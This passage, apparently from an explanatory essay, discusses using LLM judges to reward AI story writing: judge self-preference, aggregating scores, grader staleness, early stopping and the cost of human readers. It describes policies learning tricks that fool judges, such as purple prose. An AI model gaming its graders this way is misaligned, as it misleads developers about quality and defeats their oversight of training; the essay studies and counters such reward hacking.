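| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.7 / 80.5 | 69.1 / 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.3 / 75.8 | 68.3 / 70.2 |

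Under the EQ-Bench criteria, GPT-5.4 preferred its own stories and the other two judges preferred the human ones, so averaging their judgments would put the human stories first. Under the POLARIS rubric, all three preferred GPT-5.4's stories, so averaging would change nothing. Either those stories were better by that standard or the rubric caused all three judges to make the same mistake, and only readers could determine which. A developer should therefore vary the criteria as well as the judges.

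A stricter approach is to use the lowest of the judges' scores, so that a policy has to fool all of them. This is a poor choice for rewarding originality, because a daring story that three judges score highly and one scores low would get the low score, while a bland story with similar scores from every judge would lose little. Subtracting points when judges disagree has a similar effect, because disagreement is most likely on unusual writing. Disagreement is more useful for choosing which stories to show to people.

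### Fresh graders and human readers

Rajendhran and colleagues chose a general-purpose judge with a rubric partly because a trained grader goes out of date as the policy's writing changes. But a fixed judge can also go out of date, as the purple prose showed.

Retraining a grader on comparisons of the policy's latest stories keeps it current. Suppose the policy has started to fill its stories with metaphors, and 60% of readers prefer versions with fewer. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish this preference from chance. The new comparisons would also cover metaphor-heavy stories, which the grader's original data lacked. Moonshot's technical report describes continually updating Kimi K2's self-judging during training, but with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Such results may keep a judge accurate about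 facts and code, but there is less reason to expect them to correct its judgments of fiction.

Stopping training early is simpler, but requires a measure that falls when the stories get worse. The training score usually keeps rising even then, and a separate judge's score can too, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments. The POLARIS run doesn't show when to stop, because the researchers ended it after 160 steps to save money, while the training judge's scores were still rising.

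Human readers are an alternative, but they are slow and expensive. The POLARIS training stories average 2,387 words, so at 250 words a minute, reading a pair takes about 19 minutes. Reading 200 pairs would take about 64 hours, longer than the 48-hour training run, which cost under $500 including the judge. A developer could use human readers at a few points in training, but not after every batch.

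Looking for obvious tricks takes much less time. A person who reads 30 stories, which takes about five hours, has a 96% chance of seeing a trick that appears in one story in ten. The developer can then collect comparisons that target the trick, retrain the grader and resume from a version of the policy that had not learned it. For the larger comparisons, readers should say which story is more original as well as which they prefer, because West and Potts found almost no correlation between the two.
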